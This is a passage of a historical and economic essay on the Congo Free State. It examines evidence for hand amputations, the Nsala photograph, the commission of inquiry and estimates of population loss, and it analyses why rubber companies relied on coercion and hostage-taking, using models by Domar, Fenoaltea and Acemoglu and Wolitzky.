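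Soldiers and sentries also cut hands from living people. Casement describes six victims in detail. Five lost a hand in an attack, after a soldier or sentry had shot them, clubbed them to the ground or killed someone beside them. One boy said that a bullet struck the back of his neck and that he came round while a soldier was hacking at his wrist. He kept still because he thought the man would kill him if he moved. In such cases the attackers were probably collecting proof from people they took for dead or did not bother to kill. The officer in the diary mentioned another motive, which was that soldiers who had used a cartridge on game sometimes took a hand from a living man to account for the cartridge. Soldiers bound the sixth victim, a prisoner, so tightly that his hands swelled. They then beat his hands against a tree with their rifle butts, and he lost both.

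Casement could investigate only one of these accusations on the spot. A boy of about fifteen, from a village near La Lulanga's headquarters, had lost his left hand and had a bullet wound in the forearm. He accused the sentry stationed in his village. Several men said they had seen the sentry do it, and about forty people shouted their agreement. The sentry blamed a predecessor who, he said, used to cut people's hands off. Casement considered the case proved. Free State officials later questioned the boy and reported that he now blamed a wild boar, which gave Leopold's defenders a reason to attack the whole report. The case is therefore weaker than Casement believed, although the sentry, in blaming his predecessor, took it for granted that the company's men cut off hands.

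Lowes and Montero quote another witness, who said sentries cut off his or her mother's hands while she was alive and beheaded her two days later. They credit the testimony to Casement but cite Janssens, a member of the commission of inquiry, so it more likely comes from the commission's hearings.

The evidence that amputation was the standard penalty for missing a rubber quota is weak, although many people now believe it was. Abir's agents, its prisoners and their neighbours told Casement about prison, flogging, hostage-taking, deportation and forced work, but none of them described amputation as a regular punishment for delivering too little rubber. Amputation would also have disabled men whom the company needed to climb trees and cut vines. Villagers who told Casement that someone had lost a hand "on account of rubber" were generally right about the cause, because soldiers and sentries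 attacked villages over missed quotas. The attackers cut off hands during this violence, often as proof of a killing, and the victims were often women or children who owed no rubber themselves.

### Nsala of Wala

The most famous photograph from the Free State shows Nsala, a man from the village of Wala in Abir's concession, sitting on a verandah and looking down at a small hand and foot. People often take it for a picture of the penalty for a missed quota. Missionaries recorded what had happened to Nsala in letters they wrote within days.

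On 13 May 1904 fifteen sentries arrived in Wala to collect rubber. The rubber was not due for another three days, and the villagers did not have it ready. At least two of the sentries carried Albini rifles, army-type weapons which the rules required to be kept at the posts. The sentries opened fire and killed Nsala's daughter Boali, who was about five, his wife Bonginganoa and a ten-year-old boy named Esanga. They wounded three other people, one of whom fell into a river as she fled and drowned. They also took ten captives, nine of them women, and released eight of the women when the village agreed to pay a ransom.

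Nsala said that the sentries then cut up, cooked and ate the bodies. While they were busy, he picked up his daughter's hand and foot to use as evidence. The next morning he and another man brought them to the mission at Baringa, where they met Alice Seeley Harris, a missionary's wife, and her colleague Edgar Stannard. Stannard judged that the limbs were fresh and belonged to a child of about five. Harris asked Nsala to sit on the verandah with the hand and foot and took the photograph.

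The two men had already gone to Raoul Van Calcken, who ran the Abir post at Baringa. Van Calcken denied that they had shown him the limbs, but a mission employee said he had seen them do it. Another man at the mission said the two had been frightened because the "rubber white man" had told them not to go to the missionaries. Nsala's brothers came to the mission two days later and confirmed his account.

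Stannard went to Wala himself between 24 and 26 May. He examined the body of one of the wounded, who had since died, and found a bullet wound. He also treated the village chief for what appeared to be another. Villagers showed him bone fragments and told him which victims they came from. Their accounts differed about when some of the killings happened. On 4 June he and John Harris, Alice's husband, reported the case to a Free State judge, and Stannard signed a statement.

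The evidence for the shootings is strong. It includes the limbs, Stannard's examination of the dead and wounded, and several witnesses who spoke to the missionaries separately. The evidence that the sentries ate their victims is weaker, because it depends on the villagers' testimony and on bones that Stannard could not have identified himself. John Harris was also ready to believe stories of cannibalism. Robert Burroughs, who has studied the missionaries' writings, points out that Harris's description of the sentries as uncivilised cannibals resembled the language of the Free State's defenders. In either case, the sentries had killed Boali because the rubber was not ready, and her father, Nsala, kept her hand to prove it. The hand was not a penalty or, by his account, a receipt for a cartridge.

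### The commission of inquiry

Casement's report led to demands for an investigation, and in July 1904 Leopold appointed three commissioners: a senior Belgian prosecutor, the presiding judge of the Free State's appeal court and a Swiss jurist. They had the power to compel witnesses to appear. They reached the Congo in October and stayed four and a half months. They published their report in the state's official bulletin (Janssens, Nisco and colleagues, 1905).

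The commissioners' criticisms of the system count for more than similar criticisms from its opponents because of who had chosen them. They noted that even state officials had criticised the sentry system, and that missionaries at seven places, including Baringa and Bongandanga, had brought "formidable accusations" against it. They recommended that the state abolish the sentries and withdraw the companies' power to force people to work. The novelist Arthur Conan Doyle quotes their passage on the sentries in *The Crime of the Congo*, his 1909 book for the campaign against Leopold.

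Many Congolese witnesses also spoke to the commission. A newspaper report of April 1905, *The Congo, Horrors*, describes a powerful chief who came to the hearing at Baringa with twenty witnesses and 110 twigs, each standing for a person who had been killed. He was an injured party, and the twigs cannot confirm his total, but he brought witnesses to support him and made his accusation before commissioners whom the king had appointed.

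The commissioners' report described abuses in general terms, and the state published it without the testimony behind it. This makes it hard to tell how many witnesses described each practice, or how carefully anyone tested their claims. Because the testimony was missing, missionaries released their own evidence through the Congo Reform Association, a British campaign group, in the 96-page pamphlet *Evidence laid before the Congo Commission of Inquiry* (1905). The association wanted to end Leopold's rule, so it had a strong motive to print the worst cases.

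The missionaries were the only Europeans living in Abir's concession who did not work for the company or the state, and Abir tried to limit their contact with the outside world. In June 1903 its director forbade the company's steamers to carry letters to or from the missions at Baringa and Bongandanga. The missionaries had to send most of their mail more than 120 miles by canoe. At one post, an Abir agent stopped a canoe and opened its packet of letters.

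Congolese witnesses took greater risks. After Casement visited a village near Bongandanga, the sentries there arrested his host at midnight, having threatened to punish him for talking to the consul. The commission formally guaranteed its witnesses protection from reprisals, but Macalpine reports that several prominent witnesses from Baringa were later seized and deported, ostensibly because they had not delivered enough rubber.

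## What happened to the population

The chief who brought 110 twigs to the commission of inquiry was counting the dead of his own area, but no one kept such a count for the whole country. The Free State never took a general census, and Roes notes that its records contain little about the people its troops killed. Officials called punitive expeditions *promenades*, or walks. Most historians accept that the population fell under Leopold, but their estimates of the loss range from about a tenth to a half, and they disagree about how much of it his regime caused.

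### Estimating the loss without a census

Calculating the loss requires knowing the size of the population before and after Leopold's rule. The best-known early figure is Stanley's 28 million. He counted people along the Congo river and some of its tributaries and applied the result to the whole country. Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, calls this a leap into the unknown. Stanley did not know the country's exact area, and he knew even less about how many people lived away from the rivers. Explorers also had a motive to give high figures, because they wanted to attract interest in the new territories.

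The later figures, by contrast, are too low. Belgian officials kept a card for each inhabitant they had registered, and in 1925 the cards added up to 7.7 million people. Romaniuk, a demographer who directed a national survey of the colony in 1955–57, thinks the early registers missed a great many people. Subtracting 7.7 million from 28 million gives a loss of about 20 million, but much of that gap may come from overestimating the earlier population and undercounting the later one.

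Demographers can avoid Stanley's figure by starting from a reliable later count and working backwards. Romaniuk starts from the 11,789,000 people registered in 1952. He trusts the registers of that decade because the total for 1956 was within 2 per cent of his survey's. He assumes that the population had grown by 1 per cent a year since 1925, so its size in that year was

11,789,000 ÷ 1.01²⁷ ≈ 9,012,000.

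The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If growth had averaged half a per cent, the same formula would give 10.3 million. Hardly any birth or death rates are available for the years before 1925. Romaniuk puts the population in 1900 at 9 to 10 million, admits that this figure is somewhat arbitrary, and declines to estimate the population at any earlier date.

A population's ages provide another clue, because they depend partly on past births and deaths. In *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*, the Belgian demographer Sanderson compared the ages and sexes recorded in the Congo with standard mathematical models of populations. From this he reconstructed death rates for 1937 to 1956, which were higher than officials had believed. He then projected the population back from 1955 to 1885.

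The ages recorded in later surveys can also reveal a local disaster. If few children were born in a district in a given decade, or many died, the surveys will find unusually few adults of that generation. The ages cannot show whether the missing people died, moved away or were never born.

Local memories can help fill this gap. Roes cites the Ndekere, who remembered the expeditions sent against them in 1901 as a massacre that almost wiped them out. People on the upper Congo called the state's agents *Ipanga Ngunda*, "he who destroys the country". Such testimony is good evidence that a disaster happened in a particular place, but we cannot use it to calculate a national total.

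### From half the population to a tenth

In 1919 an official Belgian commission for the protection of Africans declared that the population had fallen by half since the Europeans arrived. It had no earlier census to compare with, and many officials at the time feared that the colony was emptying. In *El Congo belga entre el mito y la realidad*, Sanderson studied how Belgian colonial authors wrote about population and found the fear of depopulation in nearly all of their work.

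The American writer Adam Hochschild made the commission's claim famous in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998). He thought that local research by the historian Jan Vansina and others supported it. An official count in 1924 found about 10 million people. If the population had halved, as the commission claimed, it had once been about 20 million and had fallen by about 10 million.

Any error in the fraction greatly affects this result. If the country had lost a quarter of its people instead of half, the same 10 million survivors would imply a loss of only 3.3 million. Much of the evidence for a loss of half came from the rubber districts, and Vansina later decided that this estimate did not hold for the whole country. In 2010 he concluded that the Kuba, a people of the Kasai region, had grown in number until about 1900 and then declined by 25 per cent by 1919, mainly because of disease.

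In 2023 the political scientist Bruce Gilley went much further, attacking Hochschild's whole book in "King Hochschild's Hoax", an article for *The American Conservative*. Scholars had long doubted the figure of 10 million, with good reason. But the evidence of hostage-taking and killing comes from witnesses, a Free State court and Leopold's own commission, and does not depend on a population total.

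Other estimates start from a lower population than Hochschild's. The demographer Léon de Saint Moulin put it at 15 to 20 million around 1880, which implies a loss of 5 to 10 million if the 1924 count was right. Sanderson estimated 10 to 15 million for 1885. In 2020 he modelled three scenarios and concluded that the population could have fallen by between 1 and 5 million. He considered the low end most plausible and the high end extreme but possible.

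Population estimates for Africa as a whole also give reason to distrust colonial counts. In *African Population Projections, 1850–1960*, Manning projected the continent's population backwards from 1950 and estimated 175 million people for 1930, 25 per cent more than the usual figure. If officials in the Congo missed a similar share of people, comparing their counts with Stanley's total exaggerates the decline.

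The historians Jean Stengers, Jean-Luc Vellut and Guy Vanthemsche, whom Roes describes as agnostics, are sceptical of all attempts to estimate a total. Stengers and a co-author called the starting figures "wild guesses". The three historians stress how much conditions varied between regions and attribute most of the decline to epidemics, though they generally accept that the regime was brutal. Roes agrees that no firm total is possible but objects to treating this as a reason to set the subject aside. He would prefer historians to map the decline district by district.

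| Estimate | Starting population | Change | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hochschild | 20 million (implied) | Loss of about 10 million | The commission's "half", local research and the 1924 count |
| Saint Moulin | 15–20 million, about 1880 | Loss of 5–10 million (implied) | His own estimate for 1880, set against the 1924 count |
| Sanderson | 10–15 million, 1885 | Loss of 1–5 million | Projection backwards from 1955 |
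| Romaniuk | 9–10 million, 1900 | Little or none nationally by 1925 | Projection to 1925, conjecture before that |

For the country as a whole, Sanderson's range seems the most defensible, because he checked whether each loss was demographically possible. It is still uncertain, since the death rates he could reconstruct begin in 1937, almost thirty years after Leopold's rule ended. Romaniuk's figures conflict with Sanderson's less than they appear to, because they leave out the years before 1900, although the rubber regime had begun in the north-western district of Équateur in 1893.

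The rubber districts could also have suffered a catastrophe even if the national loss was modest. Romaniuk reports that the rubber concessions covered no more than a quarter of the country. If 12 million people lived in the Congo, a quarter of them in the concessions, and half of the people in the concessions died, the country would have lost 1.5 million people, or one in eight.

### What people died of

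Violence probably killed far fewer people than disease did. Vansina estimated that it killed less than 5 per cent of the Kuba and their neighbours, the Kete. No one has a comparable figure for Abir's concession, where the share may well have been higher. But even in very violent conflicts, most deaths can have other immediate causes. In a 2007 report cited by Roes, the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, attributed only 0.4 per cent of an estimated 5.4 million deaths from the wars in the Congo after 1996 directly to violence. It attributed most of the rest to infectious disease, malnutrition and complications of pregnancy and birth.

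Forced labour caused hunger. In Abir's concession, the men normally cleared new fields, but now they were in the forest collecting rubber, so the women had to keep planting the old fields, where the soil was exhausted and yields were falling. Sentries then took part of the harvest and the livestock. Missionaries reported a "terrible famine" across the concession in 1900. Soldiers worsened the hunger by burning crops as a punishment, and the army's columns, which had few supplies of their own, took food from the villages they passed.

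Hungry and exhausted people were less able to survive an infection. Two of the worst epidemics were smallpox and sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies and usually fatal without treatment. By one estimate, sleeping sickness killed 500,000 people in 1901 alone, though nobody could count the deaths. The diseases spread along the routes used by the state's steamers, soldiers and porters. Rubber collectors also slept in crowded, unhealthy camps.

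The agnostics' strongest point is that some of these people would have died under any government, because smallpox and sleeping sickness also killed people in places with no rubber quota. Roes answers that the population fell sharply even in areas that the main epidemics did not reach, and that forced labour made people more vulnerable to disease, although no one can measure by how much. The population also fell outside the rubber districts. The state's demands for food and porters were heaviest in the lower Congo, near the coast.

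Flight makes the local figures hard to interpret. A village could lose half its people because they had moved deeper into the forest or across a border. Travellers who found a village deserted could not tell how many of its inhabitants were still alive. Flight also caused deaths, since refugees left their crops behind.

### The missing births

A population can also shrink because fewer children are born, and Romaniuk believes this was the main reason for the Congo's losses. His survey of 1955–57 found that 22 per cent of women aged 35 to 44 had never given birth to a living child, where he would expect no more than about 6 per cent. In the Uele districts of the north-east, nearly half of women in their early thirties were childless. He blames syphilis and above all gonorrhoea, which can block a woman's fallopian tubes. Districts with more childless women almost always had lower birth rates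 (the correlation across 24 districts was −0.92).

Romaniuk used a model to show how quickly widespread childlessness could shrink a region's population. In his model, which assumes a life expectancy of 25 years throughout, a population doubles in 46 years if 6 per cent of women are childless and the average woman has eight children. If half of women are childless and the average falls to three, the population halves in 35 years.

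He traces the infections to slave traders who arrived from Zanzibar and Sudan from about 1860, well before the rubber regime. Many of the districts that supplied rubber also had exceptionally high infertility, and he thinks observers wrongly blamed the rubber for the empty villages. He cites Gemena, a northern territory in the rubber zone, which had 56 births per 1,000 people in the 1950s, among the highest rates in the country.

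Infertility is a convincing explanation for much of the decline, but Romaniuk's figures suggest that it was less important under Leopold than later. In Tshuapa, a district in the central basin, 25 per cent of women over 55 were childless, compared with 38 per cent of those aged 35 to 44. The older women had reached childbearing age by about the end of the rubber regime, and the younger ones only in the late 1920s and 1930s. In Romaniuk's model, a population grows by 1 per cent a year if 10 per cent of women are childless and shrinks by 1 per cent a year if 30 per cent are. A rate of 25 per cent would therefore shrink the population by roughly half a per cent a year, or about a tenth over Leopold's rule. Larger losses in those years must have had other causes too. This comparison is rough because it assumes that childless older women were as likely as mothers of their generation to survive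 into the 1950s.

The Free State also helped to spread the infections. Romaniuk accepts that people moving under colonial rule carried the infections beyond the old slaving areas. Abir's sentries, who came from other regions and sometimes sold the wives they had taken, must have spread them from one district to another.

Romaniuk generally scorns claims of mass death but reports enormous losses in Basankusu, where Abir had its headquarters, and in the nearby territory of Befale. A colonial administrator calculated that they had lost a quarter of their people between 1926 and 1948. Romaniuk thinks they probably lost at least as much between 1900 and 1926, and concludes that the population had fallen by at least half since 1900. Two successive losses of a quarter come to 44 per cent, so his conclusion requires the earlier loss to have been about a third. That earlier loss is also an inference,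 and much of the period it covers came after Leopold's rule.

### Whether it was genocide

The 1948 United Nations convention defines genocide as certain acts committed with "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Most historians of the Congo do not use the word, because they have found no plan to exterminate the Congolese or any group among them. Hochschild agrees, although people often cite his figure of 10 million as proof of genocide. He wrote in 2005 that "a forced labor system, although it may be equally deadly, is different".

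Some scholars consider the events genocide. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word, called them an unambiguous genocide in an unpublished manuscript of the 1950s. The historian Robert Weisbord argues that trying to eliminate part of a people is enough to qualify. The Genocide Convention covers partial destruction, but the perpetrators must intend to destroy that part of the group as such. When officers had a village massacred so that its neighbours would deliver more rubber, they intended to kill the villagers, but their aim was to get labour out of the survivors. Leopold reportedly objected to cutting off hands because they were "the one thing I need in the Congo".

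The Congo is a better test of the argument from dependence because Leopold's regime had no plan to exterminate people. It wanted the Congolese alive and working, and a great many died anyway. If the regime had wanted them dead, their deaths would not show whether the need for labour restrains a ruler.

### Which numbers matter to the argument from dependence

The weakest form of the argument is only that the population will survive. Every estimate is consistent with this, since even Hochschild's leaves 10 million people alive. But the larger the loss, the less the need for labour seems to have protected people. A ruler might accept losing a tenth of his workforce, but losing half of it would be a disaster for him too.

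The causes matter as much as the total. If infections from the slave trade had produced most of the decline, we could infer little from it about Leopold's incentives. Deaths from hunger and overwork count against the argument, because a ruler who protected his workforce would have let the men plant their fields.

Sentries shot Nsala's wife and daughter because the rubber was not ready. Their deaths are evidence against the claim that individuals will be safe, whether the Congo's total population rose or fell.

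No one has calculated how many deaths the regime caused in the districts whose labour it needed most, compared with similar districts whose labour it needed less. That would be the most useful figure. Lowes and Montero made a similar comparison, but of people who were alive a century later.

### The concession borders a century later

Lowes and Montero compared people living just inside the old Abir and Anversoise concessions with people living just outside. The borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so which side a village ended up on was largely accidental. Both sides had similar rainfall, altitude and suitability for malaria and tsetse flies. As far as the patchy records show, their population density and exposure to the Atlantic slave trade had also been similar. If living standards now change abruptly at the border, the concessions are the likely cause. Economists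 call this method a regression discontinuity design.

The data came from national health surveys of 2007 and 2014. Among people living within 100 kilometres of the borders of the former concessions, those inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than those outside. The average was five years. Those inside were also 15 percentage points less likely to be able to read and about 26 per cent less wealthy, as measured by their household possessions. Women and children inside ranked about 9 percentile points lower in height for their age among everyone surveyed, which suggests poorer nutrition or more illness in childhood.

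The size of these effects is uncertain. For schooling, the standard error implies a range from less than a fifth of a year to about 2.6 years. But the results held when Lowes and Montero changed the statistical model or left out villages close to the border. To check whether basin borders generally produce such differences, they repeated the analysis for the country's other major river basins and mostly found smaller effects. Areas around posts that had collected more rubber were worse off, which also suggests that the rubber regime caused the damage.

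To find out why the damage had lasted, Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in 2015 in Gemena, a town near the edge of the old Anversoise concession. Colonial officials founded the town in the 1920s, and nearly all the respondents traced their families to villages elsewhere, about half of them inside the concessions. Chiefs in villages inside the concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected than chiefs in villages outside, and they did less to maintain roads and schools or settle disputes. Lowes and Montero connect this with the companies' practice of replacing chiefs who would not enforce the quotas.

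People whose families came from the concessions also trusted others more and were more willing to share income. In one experiment, participants could take part of another player's earnings, and those from the concessions took about 5 percentage points more. The groups did not differ in another experiment, where participants could give away their own money. Lowes and Montero suggest that people had learned to rely on each other because they could not rely on their chiefs. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effects on schooling and wealth, because people who moved to Gemena may differ from those who stayed in the villages.

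None of this measures how many people died. The health surveys covered only the living, and there are no data on how many people crossed the borders during the rubber years. The state's soldiers also collected rubber and food by force in villages outside the concessions, so the comparison shows the additional harm of living under a concession company, not the full effect of Leopold's rule. Lowes and Montero mention 10 million deaths, and in one passage attribute them to the brutality of rubber collection, but they took the number from earlier writers and their own results do not support it.

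## Why needing workers led to force instead of better terms

Violence could increase what the rubber companies got from their workers, at least for some years, although according to the argument from dependence it should reduce what a ruler gets from people he needs. The companies needed a workforce but could do without any one collector. They were also short of labour, and forcing people to work cost less than attracting them with higher pay.

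### The workforce and the single worker

A company can depend completely on its workers as a group but hardly at all on any one of them, and each worker's safety depends on how easily the company can do without him. Abir would have lost nearly all its income if every man in its concession had stopped collecting rubber, but only about a thousandth if one man in a thousand had stopped. Under threat, his neighbours might make up even that loss, and the company did not have to recruit anyone in his place.

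Abir's rubber collectors were easy to replace because the work needed no training from the company and any man in a village could be sent into the forest. A mechanic who was the only person able to keep a company's steamer running would have been much safer. Abir had also paid nothing to acquire its collectors. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea 1984) uses estimates that put the price of a prime field hand in the American South at about $1,600 in 1860. A planter who killed such a man lost the money he could have sold him for, while Abir lost only the rubber a villager would have brought in when a sentry killed him.

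An invented district shows how killing could pay. It has a thousand men, who each owe Abir's usual quota of 4 kilograms of dried rubber a fortnight. Over a year they owe

1,000 × 4 × 26 = 104,000 kilograms, or 104 tonnes.

Suppose they deliver 60 per cent of this, which is 62.4 tonnes. The company's men then kill ten of them, and fear drives the rest to deliver 90 per cent:

990 × 4 × 26 × 0.9 ≈ 92,700 kilograms, or 92.7 tonnes.

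The company has lost 1 per cent of its workers and gained nearly 50 per cent more rubber. It would still have gained rubber if deliveries had risen only from 60 to 61 per cent of the quota.

Higher pay might also have raised deliveries to 90 per cent. With all thousand men alive, the company would then have received 93.6 tonnes a year, so the ten deaths reduced deliveries by just under a tonne. At 7 francs a kilogram, the value implied by Casement's figures, the company lost about 6,550 francs, or 7 centimes for each kilogram delivered. The men whom Casement visited at home had received about 32 centimes a kilogram. Higher pay would therefore have been cheaper than the killings only if a rise of little more than a fifth had increased deliveries by half. This leaves out the cost of the armed men, but the villages fed them.

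The calculation changes if the men were already collecting as much as they could, or if their fear wears off. If vines are so scarce that nobody can find more than 60 per cent of his quota, killing ten men only reduces the supply of rubber. If the fear lasts a fortnight, the company must kill ten more men every fortnight.

| What happens | Men alive | Share of quota delivered | Rubber in the year |
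|---|---|---|---|
| No killings | 1,000 | 60% | 62.4 tonnes |
| Ten killed once, and fear lasts | 990 | 90% | 92.7 tonnes |
| Ten killed once, but vines are scarce | 990 | 60% | 61.8 tonnes |
| Ten killed every fortnight, first year | 990, falling to 740 | 90% | 81.0 tonnes |
| Ten killed every fortnight, second year | 730, falling to 480 | 90% | 56.6 tonnes |

Even the company that kills every fortnight is ahead after two years, with 137.6 tonnes against 124.8. It falls behind in the third year, by which time more than half the men are dead. A ruler who looks only a year or two ahead could therefore show a profit while destroying a workforce he needs.

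Nobody measured how deliveries in the Congo responded to killings, so the percentages are guesses. But the companies and the state acted as if fear increased deliveries. Roes describes terror as both a deterrent and a means of enforcement. An agent who received too little rubber could not easily tell whether the men were unwilling or the vines were gone. If the vines were gone, killing people did not even serve his own aim of getting more rubber.

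### Free land and bound labour

A company could kill some of its workers because it could replace them, but that does not explain why it relied on force in the first place. Labour was scarce in the Congo, and in an ordinary market scarcity raises wages. The economist Domar (1969) argued in *The Causes of Slavery* that scarcity can also give the powerful a reason to abolish the labour market and force people to work.

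Domar took his idea from the history of Russia. From the later fifteenth century the Russian state fought long wars that taxes could not cover, so it gave its soldiers land instead. The land was useless to them without peasants, who were still free to leave. Landowners competed for peasants, and the soldiers lost them to richer nobles and monasteries. After about 1550 many peasants also moved to newly conquered territory in the east and south-east. The government gradually restricted the peasants' right to move, and by the middle of the seventeenth century they were serfs.

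Domar explains this by imagining a country with unlimited land of equal quality, where farming needs only land and labour. Suppose a man produces 100 sacks of grain a year on his own farm. Nobody can hire him for less than that, and he would produce no more for an employer, so the employer would earn nothing. Giving all the land to a class of landlords changes little, because they still have to outbid each other for workers. But once the government forbids the peasants to leave, a landlord can let each man keep 50 sacks to live on and take the other 50. Domar concludes that a society can combine any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but not all three.

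The Congo had plenty of land and few people, and Leopold wanted an income from it without paying the cost of free labour. His decrees resembled the steps in Domar's account. The state first claimed the forest and its products, but the vines brought in no money unless somebody cut them. The rubber tax then took away the villagers' right to refuse this work. The companies had one advantage over Russian landlords, because each concession had only one buyer and no rival could bid up the price of rubber. But even a sole buyer would have had to offer free villagers more than they could gain by farming, fishing and hunting at home.

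In Domar's simplest case, a landowner growing grain has nothing left after paying a free worker. But Domar recognises that the owner of unusually good land can pay the full wage and still make money, and a forest full of rubber was unusually good land. The three men whom Casement visited had received less than a twentieth of what their rubber was worth. Even after freight, duty and salaries, the company could have paid them several times as much without making a loss. So Domar's theory explains why force was attractive to the companies, but it does not show that they would have failed without it.

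He also states when an owner would gain by switching to free labour. Let Pf and Ps be what a free worker and a slave produce, and Wf and Ws what each costs. The owner gains only if

Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws.

An employer gains by freeing workers only if their extra output is worth more than their extra cost. If the three collectors had held out for ten times their actual pay, they would have cost Abir about 20 francs more, and they would have had to bring in nearly 3 kilograms on top of their 7 before the company gained anything by freeing them. Domar's slave-owner has to feed his workers, but Abir did not have even this expense, since its collectors lived on what their own villages grew.

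Domar argued that scarce labour produces serfdom only when a government is willing and able to impose it, and he treated the government's choice as something economics had not explained. The Black Death of the fourteenth century killed a large part of England's population and made labour very scarce, yet serfdom did not return. Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain this, and suggested that the landlords had been divided because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted other landlords' peasants to be free to come to them. In the Congo no such division held the government back, because the king who made the laws was also the main shareholder in the largest rubber companies.

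### Effort and care

Forced labour suits some kinds of work better than others, even where a ruler can impose it. Fenoaltea distinguishes tasks that mainly need effort from tasks that mainly need care. Pain and close supervision can make people carry, dig or row harder. They are much less effective at making people careful, partly because fear and anger help with physical exertion but not with mental work. An owner does better to offer rewards where a careless or resentful worker can do expensive damage.

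At the silver mines of Potosí, in today's Bolivia, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it were free. Fenoaltea also contrasts cotton plantations with Roman vineyards. He estimates that a slave in the American South could easily damage buildings, tools, animals and other property worth about a quarter of an average slave's price. A slave in a Roman vineyard tended improvements worth about five times his own price. Even if he had four dependants who did no work, the improvements were worth about the price of one slave per person. In the South, lumbering with slaves was very profitable, and turpentine farms, which tapped pine trees for resin, kept using pain to make people work long after abolition.

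Gathering rubber took a great deal of effort, and the company could weigh what workers brought in. They used hardly any equipment that they could damage. Under Fenoaltea's distinction between work that depends on effort and work that depends on care, an employer would expect punishment to succeed here.

But cutting the vines also required care, because *Landolphia* died easily. An agent could weigh the rubber a man brought in, but he could not see the condition of the vine. A collector who faced prison for a shortfall had every reason to drain a vine completely, even if this killed it. To make him spare it, the company would have had to let him profit from it in later years, but the state had declared that the vine was not his. Force made collectors work but did not make them preserve the vines, which were the companies' only productive asset, and the vines later ran out.

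Fenoaltea's theory is hard to apply to rubber collection in the Congo because it links the use of pain to supervision. An overseer on a cotton plantation could watch a whole gang at work, but no one could watch rubber collectors who were scattered through the forest for days.

### Guns, wages and outside options

An economic model of forced labour can deal with this problem if the employer rewards and punishes workers for what they deliver rather than for what he sees them do. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents such a model. An employer first decides how much to spend on "guns", the paper's term for every means of coercion, including guards and threats against workers' families. He also offers a worker a contract, which the worker can accept or refuse, with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails.

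A worker who refuses the employer's terms gets his outside option, ū, minus g, the harm the employer can do to him before he escapes. Suppose staying at home is worth 10 to a villager and refusing would bring him harm worth 8. Refusing is then worth only 2, so he will accept any terms worth at least 2, including terms worth less than 10 that he would have turned down without the threat.

A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work. The employer cannot see his effort, which in the model is simply the probability, a, that the work succeeds. The employer pays him only after a success. Each additional unit of harm he can threaten lets him cut that payment by one unit, so the threat saves him more money the more often he would have had to pay. If the work succeeds 60 per cent of the time, a unit of threat saves 0.6 on average, and at 90 per cent it saves 0.9. He adds guns until the cost of a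 little more coercion equals this saving:

ηχ′(g) = a.

Here χ′(g) is how fast the cost of guns rises as the employer buys more, and η measures how expensive coercion is under the country's laws and institutions. An employer who wants more effort will therefore use more force. Anything that makes output more valuable increases both effort and force, so a worker is worse off under a more productive employer. Economists usually find the opposite in free labour markets.

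Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that the employer in their model uses less force against people who have better alternatives. Making them work hard costs him more, so he settles for less effort from them. The people with the fewest alternatives work hardest and face the most coercion.

Labour scarcity therefore affects coercion in two opposite ways. Fewer workers produce less, which raises the price of their output and gives employers more reason to coerce them. But scarcity also raises wages in the free part of the economy, which gives workers better alternatives and leads employers to coerce them less. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger than the second.

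This helps explain the case that had troubled Domar. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, historians who rejected his theory had argued that the Black Death weakened serfdom by leaving vacant farms for peasants to move to. But in Eastern Europe, serfdom became stronger as the population fell. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest this was because Western Europe was then buying a lot of Eastern grain, and the East had few strong towns for serfs to escape to.

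The Congo resembled Eastern Europe more than England, but labour scarcity probably mattered less than the model's other causes of coercion. The Free State was only a modest producer of rubber, so the price stayed high because of the tyre boom rather than a shortage of Congolese collectors. Villagers also had poor alternatives, because the concessions had hardly any free employers and the law forbade villagers to sell their rubber to anyone else. Coercion cost the concessions little, since the state lent its army and villages had to feed the sentries posted among them. In the model, all three conditions favour heavy coercion, whether or not labour is scarce.

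The model can also explain why men who had worked hard still went to prison. Effort makes success more likely but does not guarantee it. The employer cannot tell bad luck from idleness, so he punishes every failure. In the Congo, an agent could not distinguish a man who had searched for ten days in a forest without rubber vines from a man who had slept. If the employer could see effort perfectly, the threat of punishment would be enough and he would never have to carry it out.

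Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that coerced workers have a reason to become less productive for their employer, or even to sabotage his property, because he coerces productive workers more. In a rubber district, a worker would therefore have a reason to keep quiet about a good patch of vines.

The basic model can explain why a company would use force, but not why it would kill people whose labour it wanted, because it assumes that punishment costs the employer nothing and that the worker survives it. To explain the killing, the model must also assume that the company expects to lose little from any one death.

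### Hostages instead of overseers

The company could not supervise a collector who was alone in the forest for a week, and he could run away. Taking hostages solved both problems. While the company held a man's wife, it could leave him unwatched and check only how much rubber he brought back.

A rubber collector could save himself by running away, but if the company held his wife captive, he would have to abandon her. Her captivity gave him a reason to return and increased the harm he suffered by refusing to work, even when he was out of reach. The company lost little by holding her because she did not collect rubber. Her absence did reduce the food supply, but her family went hungry before the company's staff did.

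Punishing groups saved the company still more work. An agent who held a chief responsible for his whole village did not have to find out which men had shirked. The chief and the neighbours knew, and now they had a reason to pressure those men. The Russian state had used the same method. Domar notes that peasant communities were jointly liable for their taxes and objected when members left, because those who stayed would have to pay the absent members' share.

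Violence against whole villages followed a similar logic. A post had too few riflemen to punish every village that fell short. If it could attack only one defaulting village in twenty, that attack had to be terrible enough to frighten the other nineteen. A state with more officials might have punished defaulters more often and less severely. Roes, drawing on the historian Jock McCulloch, observes that colonial governments in Africa had few non-violent ways to enforce their demands, because neither the market nor state authority had much hold over people.

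Paying collectors a good price per kilogram would also have solved the problem of supervision, so that problem alone does not explain the hostage-taking. Collectors paid this way would have needed no overseer, and the agent would have used the same scale. But a good price would have reduced the company's profits, while hostage-taking shifted the harm to the collectors and their families.

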